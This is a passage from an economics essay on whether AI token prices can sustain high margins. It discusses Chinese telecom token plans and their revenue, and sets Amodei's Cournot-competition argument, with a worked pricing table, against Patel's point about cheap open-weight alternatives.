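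These plans do not prove that tokens are already a commodity, although the essayist Xiong argues in *Intelligence at Marginal Cost* that anything cheap enough to bundle into a phone bill is no longer a premium technology. China Telecom also includes entertainment, restaurant and healthcare offers in its phone packages, and restaurants are not interchangeable. Xiong's other evidence, a 35-fold gap between the input prices of DeepSeek V4 and Claude Opus 4.6, is even weaker. Sellers of a commodity all charge about the same, so a large gap suggests that buyers see a difference or are badly informed. Xiong's observation that the gap has narrowed from about 100-fold in 2024 is better evidence.

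The plans do show that the cheap end of the market is easy to enter. An operator can offer hundreds of models without training any of them, much as a router or host does. China Mobile's platform includes models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, according to *从Byte到Token 电信运营商抢抓大模型关键入口* (Liu, 2026). Operators also have customers' billing details and extensive experience selling allowances. Their arrival gives buyers of cheap tokens more choice and should put more pressure on prices.

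It is less clear that many people want the plans. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, everyday questions use so few tokens that developers answer them free, so the plans mainly suit heavy users. Industry insiders told Chinese media that the main customers were government bodies and state-owned companies, according to Sixth Tone. The state is therefore both seller and buyer in many of these sales. It also supports supply through a development zone in the capital, which offers financial incentives for expanding AI computing, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing E-Town unveils city's first token economy policy package* (2026). Because the state is so involved, Chinese token prices are not reliable evidence of what competition alone would do.

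Token sales have not yet changed the operators' results either. China Mobile's and China Unicom's announcements describe the token business without giving its revenue. China Telecom's "Intelligence Business", a much wider category that includes computing power, data and applications, had revenue of 31.1 billion yuan in the first half. Telecompaper's *China Telecom's 9-month profit drops nearly 15% as revenue declines* (2026) gives 46.2 billion for the first nine months. The third quarter, the first full one with token plans on sale, therefore brought in 15.1 billion, slightly less than the average for the first two. Baburajan's *China Mobile Q3 2026 Results* (2026) reports that China Mobile's profit fell 7.9% over the same nine months. The operators attribute much of their lower profit to the tax change.

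Even a popular plan would add little to the revenue of such large companies. If a tenth of China Mobile's 1,011 million customers paid for its 5-yuan monthly plan, the plan would bring in about 6 billion yuan a year, before paying for models and computing. That is less than 1% of the company's revenue from communications.

Chinese officials and executives seem worried about repeating the history of mobile data. According to Liu, the head of the National Data Administration warned that innovation will be hard to sustain if the industry sells tokens at low gross margins for long. China Telecom's chairman wants to package tokens into finished AI services, because customers only see the tokens' value in that form. Evans, Narayanan and Kapur would all agree with him that the profit is in the product.

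Outside China, the idea is at an earlier stage. India's Reliance Jio has presented itself as a future token provider, according to *Telcos and the AI token economy* (2026) by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association. *Telcos and Tokens*, also from GSMA Intelligence, describes a period of hype about operators as token merchants and cautions that what happens in China does not always happen elsewhere.

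### The case for lasting high margins

One reason to expect high margins is that the shortage of computing capacity could last. Narayanan and Kapur attribute this view to SemiAnalysis, but argue that investment and better software will end the shortage. It showed little sign of ending in the summer of 2026. According to Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*, Amazon's chief executive said the company would spend $220 billion that year and still not have enough capacity.

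But scarcity does not guarantee high margins for token sellers, because their suppliers can raise prices too. Wing reports that SK hynix, which makes memory for AI chips, had an operating margin of 76%, about twice that of Amazon's cloud business. Planned spending by the four largest American technology companies has risen from $410 billion in 2025 to about $740 billion in 2026, and the shortage will persist only if demand keeps growing that fast.

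In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei makes a stronger case that does not depend on a shortage. He expects three or perhaps four companies to share the market, because competing takes so much money and skill. A newcomer with $100 billion to invest would have to bet on matching the established companies at everything they do, and its entry would reduce the profits that attracted it. The economics is sound as far as it goes, though Amodei has an obvious interest in believing it.

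Amodei calls the result a Cournot equilibrium, after the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. In Cournot's model, sellers choose how much to produce and the price adjusts until buyers take all of it, whereas in Bertrand's model sellers choose a price and serve everyone who will pay it. Each Cournot seller limits its output a little because producing more would lower the price of everything it sells.

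The invented market from the earlier discussion of shortages can illustrate this. There, buyers would use 500 billion free tokens a day and 100 billion fewer for each dollar per million, and a million tokens cost $1 to produce. With n equal sellers, Cournot's price is then

price per million tokens = (5 + n) ÷ (n + 1)

| Sellers | Total output, billion tokens a day | Price per million | Gross margin | Daily profit for each seller, before training |
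|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | $3.00 | 67% | $400,000 |
| 2 | 267 | $2.33 | 57% | $178,000 |
| 3 | 300 | $2.00 | 50% | $100,000 |
| 4 | 320 | $1.80 | 44% | $64,000 |
| 10 | 364 | $1.36 | 27% | $13,000 |

Three sellers would charge $2.00, the same price as in the shortage example, and would keep charging it as long as nothing else changed. If training a competitive model costs each company $80,000 a day, three can make a profit but four cannot, so a fourth has no reason to enter. Bertrand's theory, which Narayanan and Kapur rely on, would give a price of $1.00 with only two sellers.

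Which theory fits better depends largely on how quickly sellers can expand. Economists have shown that companies that must build capacity first and then compete on price can end up charging the prices Cournot's model predicts. Model companies order computing capacity a year or more ahead, so Amodei's theory fits better on this point.

A model company has to pay for research out of its gross profit. Amodei's rule is that the company makes money if its gross margin is higher than the share of its computing that goes to research. In his example, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for research and half to serve customers. Customers pay $150 billion, so the gross margin is 67% and the company makes a profit of $50 billion.

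Anthropic met this condition in the first half of 2026, with a margin of about 85% after serving costs and about 73% of its computing going to uses other than serving customers. It still made an operating loss because of staff, sales and the cloud providers' share, which the condition leaves out. Companies also set their research spending partly in response to their rivals, so competition can use up the profit even if prices stay high.

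Patel replies to Amodei that a seller's margin depends on how good the alternative is. Cournot's theory assumes that every seller faces the same high cost of entry, but a host can offer an open-weight model without paying to train it. Suppose hosts sell such a model at its cost of $1.00 per million tokens, and buyers will pay 40 cents more for a leading one. The three companies can then charge at most $1.40 instead of $2.00, and their gross margin falls from 50% to 29%. If the premium shrinks to 10 cents, the margin falls to 9%, and the number of leading companies then hardly matters.

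Amodei's comparison with cloud computing does not remove this problem, because model companies have to compete with nearly equal products that anyone can download, and cloud providers never did. He argues that margins should be at least as good as in cloud computing because models differ from one another more than cloud services do. He also ignores some rivals' reasons for entering the market. Meta can lose money on models if they help its advertising business, and China's telecom operators can sell tokens to keep their phone customers.

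Patel concludes that model companies can keep their margins only if they never stop making progress. Amodei disagrees, but accepts a possible exception if AI systems learn to build new models by themselves. That ability could then spread through the economy, and the expertise that now keeps newcomers out would no longer be scarce.
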